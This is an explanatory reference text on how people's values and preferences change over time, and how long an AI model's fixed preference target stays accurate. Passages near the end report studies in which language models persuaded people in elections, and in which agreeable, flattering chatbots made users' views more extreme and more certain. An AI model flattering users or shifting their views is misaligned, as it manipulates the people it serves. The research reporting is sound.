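People who go through an event often differ from other people beforehand. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* describes a study by Caroline Wehner and colleagues in which women who later had their first child already cared less about status than other women. Researchers who compared the two groups only afterwards could mistake this difference for an effect of motherhood.

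To measure the effect of an event, researchers need to survey people before and after it, and to follow similar people who did not go through it:

effect of the event = (after − before, for those who had it) − (after − before, for those who did not)

If new parents' scores for security rise by 0.3 while those of childless people of the same age rise by 0.2, parenthood accounts for only 0.1 of the rise.

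Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, examined this problem in three groups. The first was 131 psychology students and 65 business students in England, surveyed at the start of their first, second and third years. From the first survey, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism, and less about power, than the business students did. To check whether a few weeks at university had caused this, the researchers also surveyed 107 people who planned to start one of the two subjects eight to 11 months later, and found the same differences. Two years of study did not significantly widen the differences between the enrolled students.

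The second group was police recruits. In their second week of training, they already rated conformity and power higher, and self-direction lower, than British people of similar ages did. Nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers and some had made arrests, none of their ten values had changed significantly. But only 39 recruits completed both surveys, so the study could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more, and could easily have missed a shift as large as many adults go through in a decade.

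These results suggest that a target could stay fairly accurate when a person starts a new course or job, since people tend to choose ones that already suit them. The results provide little evidence about events that people do not choose, such as redundancy or illness. Illness, for example, can change what patients want from treatment.

Parenthood seems to change some attitudes. In a long-running British survey, women's views on gender roles became more traditional on average after they had a child, while men's did not. Men and women who had held progressive views beforehand both became more traditional, while those who had been conservative hardly changed. Some of that difference could be noise, because people who give unusually progressive answers once tend to give more typical ones the next time.

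### Moving to another country

The third group in the 2014 paper, Polish migrants to Britain, changed the most. The researchers first surveyed them within three months of arrival and then twice more, nine months apart. Of the original 418 people, 151 stayed in Britain and completed all three surveys.

At the start, the migrants cared more about self-direction and stimulation than people of similar ages in Poland, and less about power, security, conformity and tradition. Over the next 18 months, the importance of self-direction and of power each rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is 0.2 a year, roughly ten times as fast as the average changes in the Dutch and German surveys of values. However, these were the two largest changes among ten values, and no other value changed significantly across the three surveys.

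Bardi and colleagues interpret the changes partly as adaptation to British culture, because the migrants' overall values became more similar to those of British people. But the migrants valued self-direction about as much as British people did when they arrived, and more by the end. Power also became more important to them, although it matters less to people in Britain than in Poland. They had rated it even lower than British people did when they arrived, so perhaps the upheaval of moving had temporarily reduced how much they valued power, and some of the rise was a return to normal. The study can't test this because it didn't survey the migrants before they left Poland or include a comparison group who stayed there.

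Changes after migration may not last. *The New State That We Are Building* cites another study, which surveyed migrants before they moved and found that their values had returned to where they started two years after the move. An AI target updated soon after they arrived could have ended up less accurate than the old one, as with advance directives rewritten soon after a hospital stay.

### Economic crisis, war and the pandemic

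*Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) used surveys conducted every two years from 2002 to 2014, covering 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries. After the crisis, young people cared more about security, tradition and benevolence, and less about pleasure, stimulation and self-direction. They came to value power more in countries that spent little on welfare, and less in countries that spent a lot.

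Each survey interviewed different people, so these results show that young people after the crisis differed from young people before it, but not that any individual changed. An 18-year-old in the last survey was about 12 when the crisis began and might have formed different values from the start.

Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic provide better evidence because several followed the same people. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) uses data on Australians from the three years before the pandemic, from April 2020 (2,321 people) and from late 2020 (1,442 people). When the pandemic began, conservation values became more important and openness to change became less important. By the end of the year, openness to change had recovered, but self-transcendence had fallen. All these changes were larger among people who worried more about the pandemic.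 The pandemic affected nearly everyone, so there was no unaffected comparison group, but the participants' values had been stable for the previous three years, so ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation.

An average can also stay the same while individuals change. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed 187 people in July 2020, when infections were low, and again in November, during the second wave. None of the four groups of values changed on average, but individuals differed significantly in how their values changed. About a quarter said their finances had worsened since the pandemic began, and these people were more likely than the rest to place more importance on conservation values than they had before.

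Some of the pandemic's effects faded within weeks or months. Vecchione describes a Polish study in which security and caring for others became more important two weeks into the first lockdown, but most of the increase had disappeared two weeks later. Self-direction and respect for rules were still above their earlier levels. In *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023), 85 Slovenian business students rated all four groups of values lower during lockdown, and their ratings of self-transcendence and conservation later returned close to their earlier levels. Bardi, Lee and colleagues cite a study in which security also became more important after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and then fell back.

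A fixed target could therefore be wrong for a few months and then become accurate again. But a major decision made during those months, such as selling the person's house, could affect them long after their values had recovered.

### Testing the 2026 meta-analysis

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies of education, migration, war, economic crisis and other events. The analysis also covered deliberate attempts to change people's values and studies that only measured the passing of time. The overall estimate of change was 0.33 standard deviations. The table gives the main results for each group of values, also in standard deviations.

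| Group of values | All events | Time alone | Education | Economic events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Conservation | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Openness to change | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Three of the four groups of values changed more in the studies of time alone than in all the studies combined. Education, the event with the most samples, was also associated with no more change than time alone, except for a negligible difference in self-enhancement.

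The first two columns also overlap. For openness to change, the paper lists two samples for economic events, ten for education, three for migration and six for time, meaning no particular event. These add up to 21, the number it gives for "all events", so that row must include the six time samples. The same is true for conservation and self-enhancement.

Events may still have an effect. People in the studies of time alone also married, moved and lost jobs, but the researchers didn't record those events. The studies also covered different lengths of time, so we can't turn these figures into yearly rates or subtract one column from another to get the effect of an event.

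A more serious problem is that every figure is positive. The four groups form two opposed pairs on Schwartz's circle, so it would be strange for all of them to become more important after the same events. They could all rise only if the figures are based on raw ratings, which can move together, as they did when the Slovenian students' ratings all fell. Relative priorities can't all rise, since some must fall when others rise.

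Pop and David's meta-analysis probably lost the direction of change when it pooled the studies. They say they expected an effect but not a particular direction. Their largest sample has 54,931 people, exactly the number in Sortheix and colleagues' study of the financial crisis, which suggests they included that study. Sortheix and colleagues found that all three openness values fell after the crisis, yet the meta-analysis reports a positive effect of economic events on openness. That estimate combines only two samples, so a large rise in the other one could explain it, but a lost minus sign is more likely.

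If the figures ignore the direction of change, noise will inflate them. Suppose a study surveys 40 people twice, their values don't change on average, and the correlation between their two scores is 0.6. The average change the study finds will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 40) = 0.14. Over many studies, these chance results would average out to zero if researchers kept the plus and minus signs, but to about 0.11 if they dropped them.

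The studies' results also vary too much to treat 0.33 as a general effect, as Pop and David accept. I², the share of this variation that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance, was 97.7%.

The paper's strongest evidence that events matter is for conservation, which changed by 0.94 after war or terrorism (three samples) and 0.79 after economic events (two samples), compared with 0.46 for time alone. The paper reports a standard error of 5.847 for war and attributes its size to small samples, but this seems to be a misprint, because the same number appears as the test statistic. The variance in the same row implies a standard error of about 0.16. War may therefore have had a large effect in these samples, but three samples are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

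### Why a target that misses one change may miss another

The direction of change matters because changes in values tend to follow a pattern. Bardi, Lee and colleagues studied 811 teenagers in and around Germany over nine months, 129 British students over a year, another 119 over three months, and the 135 Australian adults over two years. They subtracted each person's earlier score on each value from the later one, then mapped the values, placing two near each other if they tended to rise and fall together in the same people.

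All four maps looked broadly like Schwartz's circle, with one or two values out of place. When people came to value power more, for example, they tended to value benevolence and universalism less. The pattern was loose, since the two main dimensions of each map explained only 33 to 36% of the variation in people's changes. The pattern fitted least well over three months.

The scoring method automatically produces some of the negative correlation between changes in values. Three of the studies subtracted each person's average rating, which forces the changes in the ten values to add up to zero. If all ten vary equally, the average correlation between two changes is −1/9, or about −0.11. But this alone would not make changes in opposite values more negatively correlated than changes in neighbouring ones. Temporary moods are harder to rule out. Someone who felt anxious during the second survey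 might rate security higher and excitement lower that day, and with only two surveys, the researchers could not separate such moods from lasting change.

The pattern affects some of an AI's decisions more than others. Suppose an assistant is choosing between a secure job and an exciting one. It needs to know the gap between how much its user values security and stimulation. If changes in each value have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two changes is ρ, then changes in the gap have a standard deviation of:

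σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Suppose the importance a person gives to each of two values changes with standard deviation σ, and the two changes have correlation ρ. The change in the difference between the values then has a standard deviation of 1.41σ if the changes are uncorrelated. This rises to 1.61σ if ρ is −0.3, as it might be for opposed values, and falls to 1.18σ if ρ is +0.3, as it might be for neighbours such as security and conformity. These correlations are only illustrations, but they show that a fixed target should lose accuracy fastest on choices between opposed values. Mistakes in those choices are also likely to matter most to the person.

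How well a person's values fit together might also help predict how much they will change. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (2024), Daniel, Bardi and colleagues examined 13 samples with 7,126 children and adolescents. Participants whose values fitted together less well at the start, for example because they rated two opposed values about equally, changed their values more afterwards. However, careless answers would also make someone's values look incoherent and then appear to change. The study did not include adults, so it is a weak basis for deciding how often an assistant should check whether an adult's target is still accurate.

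### Can conversations with AI speed up change?

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, mostly on university students, and concluded that deliberate attempts can change how important people say a value is. It distinguishes temporary change, in which a task brings a value to mind, from lasting change, which is more likely if the experience is repeated. An AI assistant that someone talks to every day could provide that repetition.

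Most experiments with language models have measured people's opinions and beliefs rather than their values. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was about as large two months later.

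After conversations with AI, people's political opinions moved back toward their starting point more than conspiracy beliefs did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 707 political issues. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained. Conspiracy beliefs may have been easier to change permanently because they depend on factual claims that the model could answer directly, while political opinions also depend on people's priorities and what they hear from others.

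Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by nine points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the shift, or 3.6 points, remains after a month. If opinions on the issue have a standard deviation of 30 points, the remaining shift is 0.12 standard deviations. The average change over ten years in Lersch's panels was about 0.07 standard deviations, so a single persuasive conversation could have a larger effect after a month than a typical decade of drift. But the remaining shift might disappear by the end of the year, and we can't tell from two measurements whether it has levelled off.

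In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had models argue for a candidate in real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points. The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting, and perhaps on how firmly people have made up their minds.

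In all three studies, the researchers told the models to persuade people. An ordinary assistant usually has no such instruction, and its user may be asking about something unrelated to their values, such as a recipe. These experiments show that AI can cause rapid change, but not how much it causes in everyday use.

### Could AI slow change down?

An assistant might instead repeat people's views back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, express those beliefs in their answers, and then learn from people influenced by those answers. Over time, this could entrench existing views and make them more alike. Qiu and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulations. They also found that the diversity of ideas in real ChatGPT conversations fell after new versions of the model were released.

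This is limited evidence that AI slows individual change. A new version might attract different users or encourage existing ones to use it for different tasks, and either could make their messages less diverse. A group's views can also become more alike when its members all move quickly towards the same position.

Experiments on flattering chatbots test the idea more directly. Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty, while the challenging ones did the opposite. People preferred the agreeable ones. Although agreeable chatbots shift people's views in the short run, they could also make people slower to change their minds if the extra certainty lasts.

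Most measured rates of drift, including those from the General Social Survey and the Dutch and German panels on values, predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They may not apply to people who consult an AI assistant every day.

Even a small effect of AI on the stability of values could matter over many years. If AI reduced the annual stability of basic values from the Dutch estimate of 0.982 to 0.97, the correlation after 12 years would fall from 0.80 to 0.69. If AI raised it to 0.99, the correlation would be 0.89. Rank-order stability would not capture the effect at all if millions of people used the same few models and their values all moved equally in the same direction.

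## Can people foresee how much they will change?

If people could foresee how much their preferences would change, an AI could ask its user when a target was likely to become inaccurate, and check again on that date. The best-known research suggests that people would choose too late a date. It reports an end-of-history illusion, in which people expect to change less over the next ten years than people remember changing over the last ten.

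### Four studies of the illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In their first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 took a ten-question personality test. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to take it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They measured how far apart each person's two sets of answers were, ignoring the direction of the difference.

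They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, which should roughly match if both are accurate. For example, 30-year-olds predicted how much they would change by 40, and 40-year-olds recalled how much they had changed since 30. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the change scores, and was about as large at every age.

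In the second study, 2,717 people rated the importance of Schwartz's ten basic values. The gap was much larger, at about one standard deviation. It was smaller among older people but did not disappear.

In the third study, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday. Half said whether each answer had been the same ten years earlier, and the other half said whether it would be the same in ten years. The researchers expected people to remember facts like these better than how extraverted they used to be. Again, people predicted fewer changes than those ten years older recalled.

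The fourth study tested whether the illusion costs people money. Of 170 people recruited online, some named their current favourite band and the most they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and the most they would pay to see it in the coming week. On average, people would pay $129 for the concert in ten years and $80 for the one in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for the chance to enjoy later what they like now. An AI with a target fixed at a user's starting preferences could make the same mistake when buying things years ahead.

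However, the prices may reflect more than people's beliefs about their own tastes. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that people know how their old favourite band turned out, and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times. In an online discussion, *the end of history illusion* (2013), one commenter suggested that people expected tickets to cost more in ten years. If they expected prices to rise by 4.9% a year, that would explain the whole gap.

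### When "no change" is the best guess

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection: even people who correctly predict how much they will change could appear to have the illusion. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a blog about statistics in psychology, gives an example. Suppose your extraversion score is 50 out of 100, and you expect it to change by 15 points over ten years, but don't know in which direction. You could end up at 35 or 65, so your best single prediction is the average, 50. The researchers would record that you predicted no change, even though you expected a change of 15 points.

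If c is the current score, F is the future score and E means the expected (average) value, the two quantities are:

change recorded from the prediction = |E(F) − c|

amount of change the person expects = E|F − c|

The recorded change can never be larger than the expected amount, and it is smaller whenever the person could move in either direction. People looking back don't have this problem because they can remember which way they moved. The commenter on *the end of history illusion* who raised the same objection compared it to predicting a share price. Your best forecast of Apple's share price in six months might be today's price, even if you expect it to move.

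People could seem to greatly underestimate how much they will change even if they knew the average trend. In the German personality panel, that trend was at most about 0.24 standard deviations over 12 years, and individual changes had a spread of about 0.77 around it. Someone who knew both figures, but not whether they would fall above or below the trend, would predict a change of 0.24. If changes follow a bell curve, the average size of the actual changes, in either direction, would be about 0.64. A group of people who all predicted 0.24 would therefore seem to underestimate their change by more than half.

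The same problem affects the study of tastes. Suppose someone thinks each of their five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. They would predict that each one will stay the same, because that is more likely, even though they expect two changes on average.

People in the study originally chose from four answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. Quoidbach and colleagues then reduced these to "same" or "different" to make the results clearer. The standardised effect was −0.19 with two answers but only −0.06 with the original four, so much of the gap may have come from treating people who were unsure as if they had made a definite prediction.

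The researchers had anticipated part of this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, and how much they would change over the next ten. Someone who doesn't know which way they will change can still answer "a lot", yet people again predicted less change than those ten years older reported. This is the best evidence that the illusion is more than an effect of people giving their best guess about their future selves. But the question is vague, and some people may still have answered it by picturing their most likely future self, who would be much like their present one. The researchers also had no record of how much anyone had actually changed.

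*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* reports that readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the part of the original data that allowed it and found that the illusion largely disappeared. An informal reanalysis in blog comments is weak evidence, but it agrees with the smaller effect on the four-point scale.

### Too little foresight or too much remembered change?

The gap between predictions and memories could also arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used data on 3,808 adults from the Midlife in the United States survey, who took a personality test in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. The survey used a different test, so the researchers could not compare the scores directly. Instead, they calculated how well each pair of scores agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and lower numbers mean more change.

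| Scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Actual scores about ten years apart (American survey) | 0.52 |
| Present personality and recalled personality | 0.51 |
| Present personality and predicted personality | 0.65 |

Recalled change was almost the same as actual change, while predicted change was smaller. The researchers concluded that people remembered fairly accurately and that poor predictions caused at least part of the gap between recalled and predicted change.

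But the figure for actual change includes random error from two surveys about ten years apart. People gave their recollections and predictions in the same sitting as their present scores, so a passing mood or a misread question could affect both sets of answers in the same way. If the American test had a typical reliability of 0.8, the agreement without measurement error would be about 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65, which matches the level people predicted. In that case, their predictions were about right, but they remembered more change than had occurred.

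This correction isn't decisive either. People can answer carelessly within one sitting too, which would lower the figures for recalled and predicted agreement by an unknown amount. The populations also differ, since the American sample was 55% women and the sample from the French website was 80% women.

In another follow-up, 613 people both recalled their past personality and predicted their future one, and the gap between recalled and predicted change remained. This makes it unlikely that the gap in the main study arose because its two groups understood the questions differently, but it doesn't show whether the memories or the predictions were wrong.

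If everyone's best guess had been "no change", the agreement would have been 1, not 0.65. Many people must have predicted particular changes, which raises the question of whether those changes happened.

### Following the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tested whether people can foresee how much they will change. Young Americans described themselves and predicted their future answers to the same questions. Later, they answered again and tried to recall their original answers. The study followed one group of 155 college students for a year and another group of 203 for four months, during which they graduated. Both groups answered questions about their personality and values, and the graduating students also took a general knowledge quiz.

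When the researchers measured only the size of change, ignoring its direction, they found that participants had predicted an average of 0.72 standard deviations less change than their scores later showed. Participants also remembered 0.51 less. The gap between predicted and remembered change, which is what the 2013 studies measured, was only 0.18. If these figures are right, people's memories are a poor standard for judging their predictions, because both miss much of the change.

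The direction of the changes mattered too. In the year-long study, students rated themselves from 0 to 100 on five personality traits. The researchers counted higher scores as improvements because a separate group had said they would be pleased if these traits increased.

| Students whose average score | Number | Predicted change | Measured change | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 78 | +3.62 | −12.25 | 15.87 |
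| Rose | 77 | +7.73 | +13.07 | 5.34 |

Students whose scores fell had expected them to rise, so their predictions were much further off. Molouki and colleagues concluded that people expect to change but overlook the possibility of getting worse.

Measurement error complicates this conclusion as well. When a separate sample answered the same five personality questions twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.795. With that much noise, two scores would differ by about half a standard deviation on average even if nobody had changed. The graduating students also took a more reliable ten-question personality test, with a two-week correlation of 0.923, and it was the only measure that did not follow the general pattern of underestimated change. This is what we would expect if noise had inflated the other results, but one exception is not enough to show that it did.

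The quiz has the same problem, even though its questions have right and wrong answers. Students answered a different set of ten questions each time. If a student had an even chance of getting each question right, luck alone would make their two scores differ by nearly two points on average.

Random error in the scores could also explain why the predictions were less accurate for students whose scores fell. Suppose nobody changes and everyone predicts a rise of six points, but random error lowers half the scores by 12 points and raises the other half by 12. The predictions would be wrong by 18 points for students whose scores fell and by six for the others, which is close to the actual pattern. So the larger gap doesn't prove that people are especially bad at foreseeing decline.

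Noise is a less likely explanation for the students' optimism, because the optimism shows up in the group average. Based on the table, the students predicted an average rise of 5.7 points, but their scores rose by 0.3. Such optimism could mislead an AI that asks its user what they will want next year. Alice might say she will have lost interest in fast food by then, when she is describing the person she hopes to become. But these participants were mostly in their early twenties, and neither study lasted longer than a year.

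### The dispute over life satisfaction

A longer test, *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019), used data from 2,390 people who took part in all three surveys of Midlife in the United States, which were about nine years apart. In each survey, they rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). In the second, when their average age was 55, they also predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years.

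Average life satisfaction hardly changed, going from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94, although people had expected it to reach 8.20. Younger and middle-aged adults tended to expect too much improvement, while people over 60 tended to expect too much decline. Regardless of direction, 38% of people correctly predicted the size of the change in their rating, 26% overestimated it and 36% underestimated it. Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion did not describe most people.

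Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that a stable average can hide a lot of individual change, because some people's increases offset other people's decreases. On average, the size of each person's change was 0.15 points larger than predicted.

In a final reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) pointed out that they had examined individuals too. They agreed that the average change was larger than people had predicted (0.97 points compared with 0.82), but only a minority had expected too little change. They also argued that the direction of change matters. When they took it into account, they found that people had expected too much improvement on average.

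These results are compatible. More people expected too little change than too much, so the average prediction could be too low even though most people did not make that mistake. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether "underestimating change" should refer to the average across people or to what most people do.

Neither side corrected for measurement error, which could account for the whole gap of 0.15 points. If r is the correlation between people's ratings in two surveys and R is the reliability of each rating, the share of the variation in measured change that comes from noise is:

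(1 − R) / (1 − r)

The correlation between the second and third surveys was 0.52. If this single question had a reliability of 0.7, noise would make up over 60% of the variation in measured change, and the average real change would be about 0.6 points, less than the 0.82 people had predicted. At a reliability of about 0.86, real and predicted change would be equal. The 0.15-point gap between measured and predicted change is therefore too small to establish that people expected too little change. Predictions also contain some noise, so this doesn't show that people expected too much.

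The best-guess objection also applies. Most of the people who expected too little change had predicted none, and some may have done so because they didn't know whether their lives would get better or worse.

Life satisfaction is only indirectly relevant to a fixed target, because people can be wrong about how well their life will go without being wrong about what they will want. For example, a person who expected to rate their life at 8 but rates it at 5 may have lost their job and still want the same things as before.

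### Japan and newer American evidence

Culture may affect the size of the illusion. Young (2021), in *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change*, describes two studies by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura. The first used data on about 5,000 middle-aged people in Japan and the United States. People in both countries reported more past change in their life satisfaction, family relationships and work than they predicted for the future, but the gap was larger among Americans. The second study found a similar difference between the countries for personality.

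Part of this difference seems to come from how people view their past. In *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*, Haas and Omura asked 794 Japanese people and 815 Americans to describe themselves now, ten years ago and ten years ahead. The Japanese participants saw their past more positively. Americans who judged their past selves harshly tended to have higher self-esteem, perhaps because they felt they had improved. People who like to think they have improved a lot will report more past change, which widens the gap even if they predict their future accurately.

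But beliefs about the future also mattered. According to Young, people who felt they knew themselves well predicted less change in their personality, and this feeling was more common among the Americans. Haas and Omura did not measure actual change, so their results can't show which country's participants predicted more accurately.

Hong, Charles and colleagues compared 4,803 people in the United States with 974 in Japan in *Perceived Changes in Life Satisfaction*. In both countries, younger adults thought their lives had improved and expected them to keep improving.

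More recently, Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much people change, on average, in 25 characteristics between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the Big Five personality traits among the seven most stable, but in the researchers' panel data these traits changed about as much as self-esteem and life satisfaction.

People still had a rough idea of what changes most. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports a correlation of 0.59 between people's ratings and the measured difference between ages 15 and 90. The ratings, from 0 to 11, didn't correspond to specific amounts of change, so the study shows that people underestimate change in personality relative to other things, but not that they expect too little change overall. People also rated change in the average person, and someone could judge that correctly and still be wrong about how much they themselves will change.

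### Should an assistant rely on its user's forecast?

None of these studies asked people how long their preferences would stay the same, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the most useful evidence comes from correlations that Harris and Busseri published but that were not part of the dispute. The table shows how well three earlier ratings predicted people's life satisfaction in the final survey.

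| Earlier rating | Correlation with life satisfaction in the final survey |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction 18 years earlier | 0.45 |
| Life satisfaction nine years earlier | 0.52 |
| Forecast made nine years earlier | 0.36 |

People's forecasts predicted their later ratings less well than the ratings they gave on the day of the forecast, and less well even than the ratings they had given nine years before that. The forecasts also added very little information beyond the current ratings. Among people with the same current rating, the correlation between forecasts and later ratings was about 0.07, or about 0.1 after also accounting for age.

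If preferences behave similarly, an assistant would usually do better to keep targeting its user's current preferences than to adjust the target in advance to what the user expects to want. Even so, the current target may not stay accurate.

Asking users how certain they are could be more informative than asking for a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose Ana is 60% sure that she will still put benevolence first in five years, and Ben is 99% sure. If their assistants ask "Will this still be your top priority?", Ana and Ben will both say yes. If the assistants ask how likely it is, Ana's answer gives her assistant a reason to check sooner. The larger effect in the two-answer version of the tastes study shows how much information a yes or no can lose. Researchers would still need to test whether people who are 60% sure a preference will last are right about 60% of the time.

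Users also know about some upcoming events that could change what they want. Someone expecting a baby in March or planning to retire next year can tell the assistant when to check again, even if they can't say how their priorities will change. They usually can't give the same warning about an illness or a redundancy.

A user's confidence that nothing will change deserves much less trust. It might reflect the end-of-history illusion, or the user might expect to change without knowing how. Either way, an assistant should have better evidence than this confidence before it waits longer than usual for its next check, though it could reasonably check sooner if the user expects to change.

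## How long does a fixed target remain a fair proxy?

The model below uses the correlation between a person's old and new values (0.80, for example) to estimate how much worse off they are when an AI keeps acting on the old ones. It is an illustration made for this reference from standard results in statistics, and its numbers depend on simple assumptions that often don't hold for real decisions.

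### From a correlation to a cost

Suppose an assistant is choosing a flat for Ana. Each flat has features, such as rent, quietness and distance from her work. Ana gives each feature a weight, and a flat's score is found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Keswani and colleagues described choices between kidney patients in much the same way, with a weight on each of the eight facts about a patient.

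Let ρ be the correlation between Ana's weights on the starting date and her weights now. Assume that the features vary equally and are unrelated to one another across the available flats, and that scores follow a bell curve. Assume also that each weight records how far Ana departs from what the average person wants. Then ρ is also the correlation between the flats' old scores and their new ones. With both sets of scores in standard deviations from the average flat:

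new score = ρ × old score + a remainder unrelated to the old score

If the assistant picks the best of ten flats by Ana's old weights, its choice will have an average old score of 1.54. The remainder averages zero, so the average new score is ρ × 1.54. By her present weights, the assistant could have found a flat that scores 1.54 on average, while a flat picked at random would score zero. Retained value is the share of this gain over random choice that the AI keeps:

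retained value = (ρ × 1.54) / 1.54 = ρ

The 1.54 cancels, so the share is the same for any number of flats. With ρ at 0.80, Ana gets 80% of the gain she could have had. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) describes a more general result, that a correlation directly measures how well a predictor selects as long as the predictor and the outcome have similarly shaped distributions and a straight-line relationship.

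### Many reversed choices, little lost value

An old target can pick the wrong option quite often before it does much harm. Suppose the assistant has only two flats to choose from. Their old scores differ by some amount, their new scores differ by another, and the correlation between those two differences is again ρ. The probability that both differences are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, which UBC's *Some hints for Problem 4, Assignment 4* derives in a few lines. Both are equally likely to be negative, so doubling this gives the probability that the old and new weights favour the same flat:

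probability of agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Geometrically, the old and new weights are two arrows with an angle θ between them, where cos θ = ρ. The share of choices that reverse is θ divided by 180 degrees. At ρ = 0.80, the angle is about 37 degrees, so about 20% of choices reverse. *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (2026) uses the same formula, known as Sheppard's, to calculate how often compressed data put two items in the right order.

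| Correlation (ρ) | Value lost | Choices that reverse | Average gap in reversed choices, compared with all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 14% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 33% | 75% |

At 0.98, the old target gets about one choice in 16 wrong but loses only 2% of the value, because the choices it gets wrong are mostly near-ties. By Ana's present weights, the gap between the two flats in those choices is on average only 16% as large as it is across all choices. At 0.80, the wrong choices matter more, and the share of value lost about equals the share of choices the target gets wrong.

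The kidney study found that people are also least consistent on near-ties. Keswani and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how strongly that person favored one patient over the other. The weaker the estimated preference, the more often the person's answer varied between sessions.

This makes drift hard to detect by counting reversed choices. In that study, 6 to 20% of answers varied within two weeks. In the model, with an annual stability of 0.98, drift takes one year to reverse 6% of choices and 11 years to reverse 20%.

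### Years until the target loses value

If preferences fade at a steady annual stability s, then ρ = sᵗ after t years, and retained value reaches a level L after:

t = ln(L) / ln(s)

For s = 0.98 and L = 0.80, that is 0.223 / 0.0202, or about 11 years. The table is for a target that was perfectly accurate at the start.

| Rate of change | Years to 90% | Years to 80% | Years to 50% | What the evidence supports |
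|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 a year | 10 | 22 | 69 | Personality in recent American data, over 20 years |
| 0.98 a year | 5 | 11 | 34 | Basic values of Dutch adults, over 12 years |
| 0.97 a year | 3.5 | 7 | 23 | Life goals from age 22 to 40, if they changed at a steady rate |
| 0.95 a year | 2 | 4 | 14 | Typical opinions and habits, over four years |
| 0.90 a year | 1 | 2 | 6.6 | Life goals during college, over four years |
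| 70% lasts, the rest fades at 0.90 a year | 4 | 10 | Never | Possible for adults' values and personality |

The evidence for each row covers only part of it. The 0.98 figure for basic values comes from a 12-year Dutch panel, so the 5- and 11-year estimates fall within the observed period, but the 34-year estimate is an extrapolation. The times in the opinions row are probably too short, because the four-year correlation behind them is likely too low.

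The correlation between students' life goals at 18 and their goals at 40 was still 0.49, so it took about 22 years to fall by half. If their goals had kept changing as fast as they did during college, it would have halved before they were 25. An AI that assumed the college rate would continue would have replaced its target much too often.

The figure for personality is also disputed. Replication Index's *the hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) puts annual stability above 0.99 in the American midlife survey. But Schimmack's average estimates from the German household panel are a stable component of 0.69 and an annual stability of 0.74 for the rest. With those estimates, retained value would fall to 90% in 1.3 years and to 80% in 3.4 years, and would never fall below 69%.

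The last row of the table also levels off. With a stable component c, retained value is c + (1 − c) × sᵗ, so when c = 0.7 it never falls below 70%.

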